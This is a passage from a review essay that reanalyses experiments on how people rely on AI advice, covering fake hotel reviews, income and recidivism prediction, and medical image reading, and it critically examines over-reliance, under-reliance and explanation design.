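People with shaded words did nearly as well as people who knew the model's accuracy. Lai and Tan see this as a point in favour of explanations, since a designer can get a similar improvement without pressing people to defer to the machine. But the improvement came mostly from deferring. The group with shaded words followed 78.7% of the predictions, and together with the group's accuracy this figure shows how well people chose which ones to follow. Let $r$ be the share of all cases in which they followed a right prediction and $w$ the share in which they followed a wrong one. The model was wrong in 13% of cases, and with two possible answers, people are correct when they follow right advice or reject wrong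 advice:

$$r + w = 0.787 \qquad r + (0.13 - w) = 0.725$$

This gives $r = 0.691$ and $w = 0.096$. People followed about 79% of the right predictions (0.691 ÷ 0.87) and 74% of the wrong ones (0.096 ÷ 0.13). By the traditional count, over-reliance was 74% and under-reliance 21%. Someone who followed 78.7% of the predictions at random would have scored about 71.2%, so choosing which advice to follow raised accuracy by little more than one percentage point.

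Lai and Tan found no significant difference between the two rates for this group. They found one for people who knew the model's accuracy (p < 0.001) and for a group whose highlights fell on random words (p = 0.015). Random highlights can't have helped anyone spot a wrong prediction, so which groups showed a significant difference probably means little. People shown random highlights followed the model 73.4% of the time, which was more often than people shown only the prediction but less often than people shown real highlights (p < 0.001). A good part of the persuasive effect evidently came from having highlights at all.

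Guo and colleagues reanalysed the experiment with their rational benchmark. They found that people shown shaded words and people told the model's accuracy lost about the same amount by following the model too rarely, but the second group was better at choosing when to follow it. They suggest that knowing the accuracy helped people tell when they should follow the model and when they shouldn't. This explanation is strange, because the stated accuracy was the same for every review and so gave no information about any particular one. The shaded words may instead have done some harm by making wrong predictions look well reasoned.

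Lai and Tan also gave some groups false statements about the model's accuracy, while its predictions stayed the same. People followed the model somewhat less when the stated accuracy was 70%, 60% or 50% rather than 87%. Yet people who read that it was 50% accurate still followed it more, and scored higher, than people who read nothing about its accuracy. A model that is right half the time on a two-way choice does no better than guessing, so they can't have been responding to the number in a considered way. When the statement added that the model was "correct 5 out of 10 times", people followed its predictions about 10% less often, and the advantage over no statement disappeared. Perhaps people took "50% accurate" as an endorsement until the statement explained what it meant.

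### The words of a linear model and of a network

Lai and colleagues next tested whether people could learn the model's patterns before judging reviews. In the first of three experiments, each with 480 new participants, they compared five short tutorials based on the support vector machine. Some participants read guidelines about fake reviews, others worked through ten examples with highlights, and some did both. Participants then judged 20 reviews with no further help. Accuracy was about 60% after every tutorial and lower without one, but the difference was significant for only two of the five.

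Interviews with 16 engineering students suggest why people learned so little. All 12 who saw highlighted examples were confused about why particular words counted as genuine or deceptive, and they made up their own reasons to remember them. One recited that "husband", "I" and "Chicago" were deceptive. The model also happened to classify all ten examples correctly, so the tutorial could teach people the model's patterns but never showed one of them failing.

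The second experiment gave all participants a tutorial and then varied the help they had while judging. Red and green highlights raised accuracy from about 60% to about 70%, while highlights in one colour made no significant difference. Adding the prediction to the red and green highlights brought no further significant gain. In Lai and Tan's experiment, the prediction was the most useful help shown, but it probably added little here because people could already infer it from the colours.

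The third experiment, one of the closest tests of a simple model against a complex one, compared the linear support vector machine with BERT, a transformer, on the same reviews. BERT was more accurate, at 90.9% against 86.3%. Lai and colleagues randomly assigned 80 people to each of six groups, which covered three kinds of highlighting, each with and without a tutorial. Participants saw no predictions from either model, because BERT's better predictions would have given its groups an advantage.

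| Highlighted words | Where the weights came from | Colours |
|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | The model's own weights | Red and green |
| BERT with LIME | A small weighted sum that approximates BERT near one review | Red and green |
| BERT attention | How much BERT's last layer attends to each word | Blue only |

People were most accurate with the support vector machine's words, less accurate with LIME's and least accurate with the attention words, and every difference was significant (p < 0.001). The kind of highlighting accounted for about 13% of the variation in accuracy and the tutorial for about 5%. Lai and colleagues had registered all of these predictions in advance. Among people who had the support vector machine's tutorial, 85% called it useful, significantly more than for either version of BERT. People with training and highlights reached only about 70% accuracy, well below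 either model.

The fair comparison for model type is with LIME, which used the same two colours. In that comparison, the simpler and less accurate model helped people more. The comparison with the attention words is weak evidence about model type, because those highlights were all one colour and the second experiment had already found that one-colour highlights barely help.

One likely reason is that the linear model's explanations are consistent. It has a single weight for "Chicago", so the word has the same colour in every review and people can learn what it means. LIME estimates new weights for each review, so the same word may count against one review and in favour of another. Lai and colleagues cite their earlier finding that important words vary more for deep models than for simple ones.

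Another possibility is that people followed the dominant colour. The support vector machine's red and green words are the largest terms in the sum that decides its prediction, so the dominant colour usually matches that prediction. LIME's words for BERT come from an approximation, and BERT also uses word order and context, which ten coloured words can't show. People would then do better with the support vector machine because its dominant colour indicated the right answer more often, even if they understood neither model. Checking how often the dominant colour matched the truth in each group would help to separate the two explanations.

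This experiment measured accuracy, not reliance, because participants had no recommendation to follow or reject. It is good evidence that highlights from a linear model are more useful than highlights from BERT when people have no other help, but it doesn't show that people would be better at rejecting a support vector machine's wrong predictions than BERT's. If predictions were shown, someone who always followed them would do better with BERT because it is more accurate.

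### First answers on a task people can't do

Schemmer and colleagues ran a two-stage hotel-review experiment with 200 participants, who received advice from a support vector machine. They report that explanations influenced how appropriately people relied on the advice.

Their two scores, RAIR and RSR, are especially useful for this task because persuasion and understanding would affect them differently. If highlights only make the advice more convincing, people will switch to it more often whether it is right or wrong, so RAIR will rise and RSR will fall. If highlights help people judge the advice, RAIR can rise without RSR falling.

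The task measures RAIR better than RSR. If people's first answers are random guesses, right half the time, and the model is right 87% of the time, about 43% of cases count towards RAIR and only 6 or 7% towards RSR. Researchers can increase the RSR share by picking more reviews on which the model errs, but participants then get less accurate advice than the model normally gives.

*How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) later used the same two scores on the same kind of task. In one condition, the researchers gave ChatGPT a review and a label and asked it to explain in under 50 words why the review was genuine or deceptive. The explanation therefore supports whichever label the researchers supply. It has no connection with the classifier's calculation, whereas highlighted words have some, and a reader who can't judge the review is unlikely to notice this.

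### Practising on the adviser's mistakes

People who can't tell when advice is wrong might learn to by practising on wrong advice. *To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024) tested this with hotel reviews, in an exercise called debugging. The task was the same as in Schemmer's study, but the adviser was BERT with LIME highlights instead of a support vector machine.

The analysis covers 234 people from the online platform Prolific. Each judged ten reviews, worked through eight more, then judged another ten. In both sets of ten, they answered alone before seeing the AI's advice, which was right eight times out of ten. Nobody told them its accuracy. For three of the four groups, the middle eight reviews were debugging exercises. Participants corrected the colours of highlighted words, said whether the AI's advice was right and then received feedback. The advice was wrong in half of these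 exercises, and in half, the highlights did not help participants find the answer. The fourth group judged the same eight reviews normally, without feedback.

He et al. expected people to rely on the AI more appropriately after the debugging. The table shows the results for the three debugging groups combined and for the group that saw the AI's mistakes first.

| | All debugging groups: before | After | Mistakes first: before | After |
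|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Final answers that matched the advice | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Disagreements in which people switched | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.29 |
| RAIR | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.29 |
| RSR | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.61 |

People became significantly less accurate. They also seemed to accept less of the good advice. For the group that saw the mistakes first, the change in RAIR was significant in one test but not in a follow-up. The changes in reliance for the three groups together were not significant.

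He and colleagues suggest that early exposure to the AI's weaknesses made people less willing to rely on it. This is plausible, because the AI was right only half the time in the exercises, far less often than in the main task. But other results count against this explanation. Across all four groups, people on average thought the AI had been right 5.81 times out of ten before the middle part and 5.79 times after it. The changes in reliance also didn't differ significantly between the four groups, one of which had done no debugging. Some of the fall in reliance may be due to tiredness, because the session took 51 minutes on average and the researchers had planned for 30.

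Participants may also have learned the wrong thing from the feedback. He and colleagues decided which highlights were correct by adjusting LIME's output to fit the guidelines about fake reviews. A participant who learned to produce the "correct" colours would have learned how to apply the guidelines to a review rather than how to recognise when BERT goes wrong. Such a failure isn't unusual. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, seven reported that an intervention improved appropriate reliance, five reported that it made reliance less appropriate, and six reported no clear effect.

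The results from before the exercises are at least as telling. People gave up a right answer for wrong advice in 36% of the cases where they could, and a wrong answer for right advice in 38%. On these figures, they switched almost as readily when the advice was wrong as when it was right. (The averages are rough, since each set of ten contained only two wrong recommendations, and the overall switching rate of 34% is lower than both figures.)

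People followed BERT much less than Lai and Tan's participants had followed the support vector machine. Across the whole debugging study, their final answers matched the advice 66% of the time, compared with 78.7% for Lai and Tan's group with shaded words. The studies differed in too many other ways for this gap to show that people rely less on a neural network. In the debugging study, He and colleagues asked for a first answer, which tends to reduce reliance whatever the model. They also recruited from a different platform and gave everyone guidelines about fake reviews. The two groups saw different highlights and a different mix of reviews.

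### When following nearly everything is sensible

It is unclear what better judgement would have looked like in these experiments, even though participants seem to have judged poorly. Someone who can't tell a genuine review from a fake one can't spot a wrong prediction either, so her best policy is to follow every prediction. In Lai and Tan's experiment she would have scored 87%, more than twelve points above the best group, but the traditional count would put her over-reliance at 100%.

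Guo and colleagues' reanalysis supports this view. The model alone outperformed people using the model, whichever kind of help they received. Even the rational decision-maker in their benchmark would have gained only slightly from having people's judgement in addition to the model, and the true gain may be smaller because their method tends to overstate it. Guo and colleagues conclude that the experiment was poorly suited to studying complementarity. By their definition, these participants relied on the model too little.

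Lai and colleagues found in their second experiment that 26 of the 320 people who had red and green highlights (8.1%) outscored the model on their 20 reviews, compared with 2 of 480 in the first experiment. They take this as a sign that people and AI together could outperform AI alone. But the 8.1% is no evidence of skill, because someone who copied the model and overruled it once, at random, would beat it about 14% of the time, which is how often the model is wrong.

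The objection seems right about the scores. On this task, a high rate of following wrong advice doesn't show that people were careless, and trying to reduce it would probably make their decisions worse, as the debugging study may have done. The objection is a less convincing defence of how people behaved. Many of them had no idea how accurate the model was. They followed it more when random words were highlighted, or when they read that it was right half the time, and neither is a reason to think a prediction is correct. Following the model more was a good policy here, but the same cues would also have led them to follow a bad model more.

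The policy is also good only while the model stays accurate. The figure of 87% applies to reviews from the same collection of Chicago hotels, half of them written by paid workers. Lai and Tan point out that a cheat could copy a genuine review word for word, and no model that reads only the text could then tell the two apart. *Dissenting Explanations* gave participants 20 reviews of which the model misjudged eight, so following every prediction would have scored only 60%. A person with no skill at the task could not have noticed the difference. (The paper also puts unaided accuracy at up to 62%, citing Lai and Tan, but their 61.9% is for people who could see the model's prediction. Unaided, people scored 51.1%.)

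Hotel reviews can test whether people will defer to a classifier that is more accurate than they are, but they are a poor test of whether people can catch its mistakes, because people can't easily check the advice for themselves. Advice should be easier to check in leaf classification, which Yang and colleagues used in 2020 to test whether displays of examples lead to over-trust or under-trust in a classifier. Someone who knows no botany can still compare a leaf with pictures of labelled leaves and see that the shapes don't match. Comparing similar reviews doesn't allow this kind of check, and in Lai and Tan's experiment, seeing similar reviews didn't significantly help people who weren't shown the classifier's prediction. Lai and colleagues expect text and images to differ in this way because understanding a text depends on culture and life experience, while interpreting an image relies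 on basic visual cognition.

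## Logistic regression and tree ensembles on recidivism, income and loan cases

Most people have some idea of what raises a salary or makes a defendant likely to reoffend, but they know little about fake hotel reviews. In experiments on income, recidivism and loans, each case is a row in a table, listing for example a person's age, education and occupation, and participants usually see the same columns as the model. Working alone, they are right about 65% of the time, compared with 51% for hotel reviews. The models' accuracy ranges from 62% to 84%. Because the gap between person and model is smaller than for hotel reviews, participants should have more opportunities to improve on the model's predictions by overriding them.

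### What a user sees of a forest

A logistic regression with eight inputs needs eight multiplications and a sum to make a prediction, whereas a random forest with 500 trees, each ten questions deep, may go through 5,000 yes-or-no questions. Suppose 290 of the trees predict that an applicant will repay a loan and 210 predict that she won't. A loan officer could read any one tree and check that its prediction follows from the application, but that would cover only one vote in 500. Reading all 290 trees in the majority would give the officer hundreds of partial reasons and no simple explanation of the result, because the trees reach the same prediction by different routes.

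Users can't see most of this difference, because the screen typically shows only the predicted category, sometimes a confidence score, and a feature attribution with one bar for each column. SHAP calculates each bar as the change in the prediction when that column's value becomes known, averaged over every order in which the columns' values could become known.

For example, suppose a forest estimates a person's chance of a high income at 25% with no information about them, 40% given only their education, 45% given only their marital status, and 80% given both. Education adds 15 points when it comes first and 35 when it comes second, so its bar is the average, 25 points. Marital status adds 20 or 40, so its bar is 30 points. The two bars add up to 55 points, the full rise from 25% to 80%.

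But the bars don't show that the two columns count for more together than separately. A forest can detect such a combination automatically, while a regression can't unless someone adds it as an extra input. Yet a regression could produce bars of the same length, so a user who sees only a score and some bars can't tell which kind of model produced them.

*Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) used a random forest that predicted income with 76% accuracy, and showed its advice with LIME or SHAP attributions. In some cases the researchers kept the model the same but randomly hid or exaggerated the contributions of certain features in the explanation to see how people would react.

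### Can people improve on a risk score?

Research on recidivism, or reoffending, often uses records from COMPAS, a system that assigns risk scores to criminal defendants in the United States. Green and Chen (2019) asked people to estimate risks for defendants and loan applicants, and gave them feedback on their answers. Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2021) report in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* that these participants did no better with an explanation than with the prediction alone. They don't say in their summary which model made the predictions.

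Alufaisan and her colleagues then ran a simpler test with 300 people from Mechanical Turk. Half judged whether defendants would reoffend within two years, and half judged whether people had high or low incomes. The researchers tried a logistic regression, a random forest, a support vector machine and a neural network on each dataset and kept the most accurate, which was a support vector machine with a radial kernel for reoffending and a neural network for income. The experiment therefore provides no direct evidence on logistic regression or random forests.

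In each task, 50 people had no AI, 50 saw a prediction, and 50 saw a prediction with an "anchor", a short if-then rule that almost always determines the prediction, whatever values the other columns hold. An invented example is "if the defendant is under 25 and has more than five prior offences, predict reoffending". Participants judged 50 cases in a one-stage design and learned the correct answer after each.

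| | Reoffending (support vector machine) | Income (neural network) |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy of the advice | 69.2% | 83.9% |
| Effect of the prediction on people's accuracy | Not significant | Improved it (p < 0.01) |
| Further effect of the anchor | Not significant | Not significant (p = 0.28) |
| People who beat the advice, without an anchor | 10 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| People who beat the advice, with an anchor | 3 of 50 | 1 of 50 |

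People without AI correctly predicted whether 63.7% of defendants would reoffend. Following every AI recommendation would have raised their accuracy by only five or six percentage points, which may be why the predictions made so little difference. The researchers had expected explanations to help more people beat the model, but only three people did so with explanations, compared with ten without. These numbers are small, so the difference could be due to chance.

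Participants agreed with right advice more often than with wrong advice (p < 0.001), and anchors didn't change how often they followed the model. Alufaisan and colleagues take the difference as a sign that people could partly tell when the AI was wrong. But with the one-stage design, the same difference could appear even if people ignored the advice. Someone who ignored it and was right 64% of the time, whether or not the model was right, would match 64% of its right recommendations and only 36% of its wrong ones. Many participants may have behaved somewhat like this. Of the 135 people with access to the AI whose comments on strategy the researchers could classify, 80 mentioned only the data and 16 said they had mainly followed the AI.

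The experiment provides little evidence that people can judge the quality of a risk score case by case, and there is fairly good reason to doubt that a short rule helps them do it.

Chiang and colleagues (2023) compared groups with individuals on COMPAS cases. Raees and Papangelis report that the experiment measured both over-reliance and under-reliance, and they cite it when listing a second opinion among the interventions that improved appropriate reliance. Their review gives no rates for groups or individuals and does not identify the model. The label "improved" is also too coarse to be much use here, because a group that followed more advice of every kind would under-rely less but over-rely more.

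### A confidence score doesn't help if both are wrong together

An attribution shows what pushed a prediction one way or the other, but a person deciding whether to follow the prediction may care more about how likely it is to be right. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) compared these two kinds of information. In the first experiment, 72 Mechanical Turk workers judged whether individuals in 1994 US census data earned more than $50,000. The paper says that gradient-boosted trees selected the eight columns used in the task, but it doesn't name the type of model that gave the advice.

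Participants got more preparation than usual. They had 20 practice cases, and next to each column they saw how many people out of ten with that value earned above the threshold (five for executives and managers, for example). They first answered alone, then saw the AI information, chose between their own answer and the model's, and learned whether each answer was right. Half of them saw the model's prediction before choosing, while the others had to choose without seeing it.

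Some participants also saw a confidence score, stated as how many times out of ten the model was right about similar individuals. The researchers took eight cases from each of five confidence bands, from 50–60% up to 90–100%. If the scores are reliable, the model should be right in about 55% of cases in the lowest band, 95% in the highest and 75% overall. Participants did see 75% accuracy, although the model was 84% accurate on an ordinary sample.

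People who saw the model's confidence scores switched to its prediction more often overall than people who didn't (p = 0.035). They did so mainly when its confidence was above 80%, and seemed to switch slightly less when it was below 60%. People without scores switched about equally often at every confidence level. Zhang and colleagues call this improved trust calibration, though they measured reliance. People's final answers were no more accurate with the scores.

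As in the earlier example of 100 cases, a person gains from overruling a model only if the model is wrong in most of their disagreements. Participants were less accurate than the model in every band, even the lowest, so someone who switched to the model's answer at each disagreement would have gained more right answers than she lost in each band. Participants seldom disagreed with the model where it was strong. The scores correctly showed where it was weak, but participants also found those cases hardest.

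This also shows that people can rely more on advice when confidence is high without relying on it appropriately. Participants who became warier of low-confidence advice behaved as designers hope, but on average their wariness led to fewer right answers.

In half of the conditions, Zhang and colleagues tried to give participants an advantage by withholding marital status, the most important column, from the model and telling them so. This made no significant difference to how often participants switched to the model's prediction. The model's accuracy fell only from 84% to 83% without that column, so participants hadn't gained much of an advantage. By contrast, a doctor who has examined a patient may know far more that isn't in the record.

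The experiment on attributions was much smaller, with nine new people who saw a bar chart of Shapley contributions instead of a confidence score. They switched about as often as people who saw only the prediction (p = 0.66) and less often than people who saw confidence scores (p < 0.001). They did not switch more often when the model was confident. The bars carry some information about confidence, because bars pointing in opposite directions nearly cancel out when the model is undecided, but a reader would have to add up their lengths to notice. With nine people in each group, the experiment was too small to show that attributions have no effect on reliance.

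### People's confidence in themselves

A person choosing between her own answer and a model's also needs to know how likely her own answer is to be right. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Are You Really Sure?*, tested whether people rely on a model more appropriately when they judge their own accuracy better. The model was a logistic regression that predicted income from eight columns of data. They chose this kind of model partly because its confidence scores usually match how often it is right. Other kinds of model can produce scores that are too high or too low, so two models that both show "80% confident" on the screen may be right at different rates.

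They measured self-knowledge with expected calibration error, which groups a person's answers by how confident she was and compares confidence with accuracy in each group:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}\,\left|\text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m\right|$$

Here $n_m$ is the number of answers in group $m$ and $N$ is the total. Suppose someone gives ten answers with 60% confidence and ten with 90% confidence, and gets six right in each group. The error is zero for the first group and 0.3 for the second, so the overall error is 0.15. This person can't tell her right answers from her wrong ones, and will probably defend too many of the wrong answers she feels sure about.

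In the first study, 94 people recruited through Prolific judged 20 cases in a two-stage design and stated their confidence in each first answer. The model was right in nine of the ten cases where its confidence was high and six of the ten where it was low. Ma and colleagues used the traditional measures, which divide by the number of wrong recommendations (five) or right ones (15).

People with poorer self-knowledge tended to show more under-reliance and over-reliance, with rank correlations of 0.40 and 0.34 respectively. Poor skill at judging incomes could explain both correlations, even if misplaced confidence didn't cause the poor reliance. Both reliance measures count wrong final answers, so people who judge incomes badly will tend to score badly on both. If they are as confident as everyone else, their calibration error will also be high.

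Showing the model's confidence reduced over-reliance but increased under-reliance, with no significant change in accuracy. People apparently became more cautious about the advice in general. Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, had found that people switched to the model's answer more often when they saw scores. Their participants had watched the model succeed through 20 practice cases. Ma's had only two practice examples, so seeing a score may mainly have reminded them that the model could be wrong. The studies also differed in other ways, and neither tested this explanation.

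Ma and colleagues next compared three ways of helping people match their confidence to their accuracy, without AI advice. Participants considered why their answer might be wrong, bet on their answer, or were told after each case whether they had been too confident or not confident enough. Considering why they might be wrong and getting feedback both worked, although people found the former more demanding and less pleasant.

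A third study included the AI again and is the better test of cause and effect. Calibrating people's confidence reduced under-reliance and made decisions more accurate, but did not reduce over-reliance. One likely reason is that people and the model make some of the same mistakes, as Zhang and colleagues had found on the same kind of task. Someone who realises she is unsure has good reason to accept advice, and she will accept it whether it is right or wrong. To reject a wrong recommendation, she needs to be right and know it, which is less likely in cases the model gets wrong.

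### A language model argues about a forest's advice

Few experiments report reliance on a random forest. Behzad and colleagues did so in an experiment where a decision tree predicted the forest's errors, as did Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) in *From Text to Trust*. Li, Zhu and colleagues trained one forest to predict income, with 76% accuracy, and another to predict reoffending, with 62%. They report over-reliance and under-reliance separately, using the traditional measures, but the rates appear only in plots, and the text gives only the statistical tests.

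The participants read short comments by GPT-4, a large language model made by OpenAI, on how each column might have contributed to the forest's recommendation. GPT-4 was given the record and the forest's answer but had no access to the forest's calculation, so its comments were plausible arguments about the recommendation, not explanations of the forest. Its instructions described the work as an academic study aimed at enhancing trust in AI advice. GPT-4 was also less accurate than the forests, at 59% on income and 56% on reoffending, so it could not have judged their recommendations well.

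In the first experiment, 134 people judged incomes and 150 judged defendants, and each person judged 15 cases. They saw the forest's recommendation alone, with all the comments at once, or with the comments one at a time in random order. Accuracy, over-reliance and under-reliance did not differ significantly between the groups on either task.

Li and colleagues then built software to choose the comments. For each case, it predicts how a typical person would answer alone and combines this with the forest's recommendation into a target answer, which tends to be more accurate than either. It also uses earlier participants' behaviour to estimate how each comment would shift a reader's decision. It shows the comments most likely to lead the reader to the target answer and stops when no remaining comment would help.

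The researchers tested this on new participants, 447 for income and 397 for reoffending. On both tasks, people who saw the chosen comments over-relied significantly less than people who saw only the recommendation (p = 0.028 for income and p = 0.002 for reoffending). Their under-reliance was not significantly lower than that of any other group that had advice. On income, they were more accurate than the recommendation-only group (p < 0.001). On reoffending, the paper lists significant accuracy gains over every other group except the recommendation-only group.

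Li and colleagues also added a group that worked alone, and calculated how often their answers would have matched the forest's wrong recommendations by coincidence. This gave the one-stage design a baseline for mistakes people would have made anyway. On reoffending, people who saw the chosen comments agreed with wrong recommendations less often than the group that worked alone (p < 0.001). Evidently, the comments helped some people avoid mistakes they would have made on their own.

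The table shows how the software managed this. It gives the share of first comments that supported the forest's recommendation.

| | Forest right | Forest wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 59% | 25% |
| Reoffending | 51% | 38% |

When the forest was wrong, people mostly read reasons to doubt it. They also read fewer comments, about three per income case instead of nearly five. To check that reading fewer comments wasn't what improved accuracy, the researchers ran another experiment, with 50 people per group on each task, in which everyone read about the same number. People were still more accurate on both tasks with the chosen comments than with comments in random order.

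Another group saw GPT-4's comments ordered by how much each column had mattered to the forest, according to LIME. This order at least roughly reflects the forest's actual calculation, but it led to less accurate decisions than the software's choice, which was based on what would influence the reader (p = 0.041 and p = 0.047).

The result probably doesn't show that people's judgement improved. The software had already determined whether they should follow the forest, and it steered them towards that target answer by controlling what they read. They may have learned nothing about spotting the forest's mistakes. Li and colleagues warn that someone could use the same method to push judges towards harsher decisions about certain groups. If the target answer is reliable, a more honest design might show it as a second recommendation, an option the experiments didn't include.

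### Asking a model about a loan decision

He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025) studied loan applications, using gradient-boosted trees to provide advice and a conversational explainer to answer users' questions about a prediction. Li and colleagues describe an earlier system of this kind that uses a language model to interpret each question, then matches it to an answer prepared in advance. A loan officer could, for example, ask only which columns mattered most.

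Raees and Papangelis report that the loan experiment used two or more stages and measured RAIR and RSR, but they don't give the scores. They cite it for the warning that such scores may not capture reliance if participants make little effort. This is a particular concern when explanations are given through conversation, because a participant who asks nothing gets very little explanation.

Their tables also list a 2023 loan experiment by He and colleagues that used a regression as the adviser. Both experiments used crowd workers, loan data and the same two scores, so they match more closely than most pairs of studies with different models. However, the 2023 study's explanations covered the model as a whole, while the 2025 study's covered individual columns. A gap between their scores could therefore come from either the model or the explanations.

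### The same forest trained on lopsided data

von Felten and colleagues kept the type of model, the task and the display the same and changed the data on which they trained the model. Their adviser was a random forest with 500 trees that used ten symptoms to decide whether a fictitious patient had a cold, influenza or dengue fever. One version learned from equal numbers of each disease. In the training data for the other version, about nine in ten cases were dengue, an example of class imbalance.

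The researchers wanted to know how this imbalance interacts with base-rate neglect, the tendency to ignore how common something is. Breast cancer screening is a standard example. Suppose 10 in 1,000 women have cancer, and a mammogram detects 8 of them but gives a false alarm for 99 of the other 990. Only 8 of the 107 women with a positive result have cancer, or about 7%, but many people, including doctors, estimate a much higher figure.

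The 46 participants read that colds are extremely common and dengue is very rare, with only six locally acquired cases reported in Europe. They then judged 60 patients with each version of the forest, in random order and using a two-stage design. The researchers selected 30 right and 30 wrong predictions from each version, so both versions seemed equally accurate.

| | Balanced training data | Mostly dengue |
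|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the same test data | 81.9% | 73.2% |
| Accuracy of the advice participants saw | 50% | 50% |
| RAIR | 0.55 | 0.12 |
| RSR | 0.58 | 0.75 |

With the lopsided version, people accepted right advice in only 12% of the cases where it could have corrected them, and they kept more of their own right answers when the advice was wrong. Both differences were significant (p < 0.001 for RAIR and p = 0.011 for RSR). Von Felten and colleagues suggest that people noticed the pattern in the errors and stopped relying on the advice. These are among the few separate scores for right and wrong advice from a random forest. They show how much reliance can vary within one family of model when only its errors change. If a forest and a neural network differed this much, it would look like strong evidence that model type matters.

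Part of the under-reliance was probably reasonable. Someone who has just read that dengue is very rare has reason to doubt frequent diagnoses of it. But the researchers drew half their cases from the lopsided version's correct predictions, many of which would have been real dengue cases. Participants who relied on the stated base rates would have rejected much of this correct advice and scored badly.

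Participants rejected most of the advice that could have corrected them, but it still influenced them. As they worked through the cases with the lopsided version, they chose dengue more and more often in their first answers, before seeing the advice for that patient. With the balanced version, they chose it less often as they went on. This is a problem for two-stage designs in general, because RAIR and RSR treat the first answer as the person's own. If earlier advice has already shaped that answer, a participant can agree with the model from the start, and the case is then excluded from both scores.

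## Convolutional networks on medical images and photographs

A radiologist who gets advice from a convolutional network can usually see the same image the network used. She has also trained for years to read such images, whereas most people who judge hotel reviews have no training, so she can check the advice against the evidence. Experiments in medical imaging have still found plenty of over-reliance, as well as signs of under-reliance. The over-reliance suggests that being unable to check advice isn't the main reason people follow it when it's wrong.

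### Skin lesions and three kinds of help

*Human and artificial intelligence make a great team* (Tschandl, Rinner and Kittler, 2020) describes an online game in which people diagnosed pictures of pigmented skin lesions, first alone and then with a network's help. The network provided a probability for each possible diagnosis, a single probability that the lesion was malignant, or a set of similar pictures.

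According to HealthExec, 302 people from 41 countries took part. More than half were dermatologists, and most of the others were trainees or general practitioners. The full list of probabilities raised their accuracy from 63.6% to 77.0%, but neither of the other forms of help improved it.

Tschandl and colleagues think the similar pictures took too much time and thought, because people tended to ignore them as the game went on. The single probability of malignancy probably failed because someone who sees a figure of 80% still has to choose between melanoma and other skin cancers.

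Inexperienced people gained most from the network, and experts who were confident in their diagnosis gained little or nothing, as co-author Monika Janda told Create Digital. The experts had fewer mistakes to correct, so even perfect use of the advice would have helped them less. Their smaller gain therefore need not mean that they relied on it too little.

The researchers also tested the effect of a faulty network. Whenever the network gave the correct diagnosis the highest probability, they switched the probabilities so that a random wrong diagnosis ranked highest. Both novices and experts then did worse than they had without help. The screen looked the same as before, so they could detect the error only from the lesion itself. Tschandl and colleagues point out that people need some trust in the network to benefit from it, but that this trust also makes them vulnerable to its errors.

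Later work also found a gain in accuracy. *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology* (2025) reports a test of PanDerm, a foundation model (a large network trained on broad data so that it can do many tasks). The accuracy of 41 clinicians rose from 69% to 80% when they saw PanDerm's probabilities for seven kinds of lesion, and the least skilled clinicians gained the most.

The idea that people and AI do better together than either does alone has held up less well. Tschandl and colleagues found that people and AI together did better than the AI alone, but the PanDerm model was right 81% of the time without any clinician. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effect on Dermatologists’ Accuracy* (2020), a study of melanoma, the algorithm alone did better than dermatologists who had its help. The dermatologists probably gave it too little weight in that test, but they were judging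 a picture without the patient's age or history, so the result doesn't show that they should defer to the algorithm in a clinic.

### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a category supposedly suggested by an AI system. The AI was simulated, as *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) points out, so its errors did not come from a real network.

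The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows the share of mammograms that the radiologists graded correctly.

| Experience | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

A radiologist who gave the wrong grade when the suggestion was right must have rejected the suggestion, so under-reliance, as traditionally counted, was between 18% and 20% in all three groups. Over-reliance is harder to calculate because a radiologist who rejects a wrong category may choose another wrong one. It was at most 80% for the least experienced group and at most 55% for the most experienced.

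The gap between the two columns doesn't measure the harm done by bad advice, because the figures come from different mammograms. Diagnostic Imaging notes that the researchers didn't compare them with readings made without AI. The 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions may have been hard to grade anyway.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) includes this missing comparison. Nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) in 20 brain scans, with and without AI. Where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers rated the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI but only 7 of 30 with it. The number fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced ones. By these figures, each group had only three readers, but the results support Dratsch and colleagues' finding that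 experience offers some protection.

*The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, a 2026 MIT study of skin disease, reports that wrong advice did not mislead primary care providers, while non-experts became more accurate largely because they deferred to the AI. The result for clinicians is hard to reconcile with the finding that experts did worse when Tschandl and colleagues scrambled the AI's probabilities. However, the MIT study used different displays, and its AI's mistakes may have been easier to spot.

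### Missed cancers and false alarms

A network's mistakes strongly affected mammogram readers in a British study, despite their median of 14 years' experience. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) asked ten readers from the national breast screening programme to interpret 60 mammograms without AI. Six weeks later, they interpreted the same mammograms with a commercial system that marks suspicious regions and scores each from 0 to 100.

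The researchers deliberately included many of the system's mistakes, with 14 cancers it had missed and 14 healthy cases it had flagged. They measured sensitivity, the share of cancers readers found, and specificity, the share of healthy cases readers cleared.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers the AI missed: median sensitivity | 71% | 39% |
| Healthy cases the AI flagged: median specificity | 21% | 39% |

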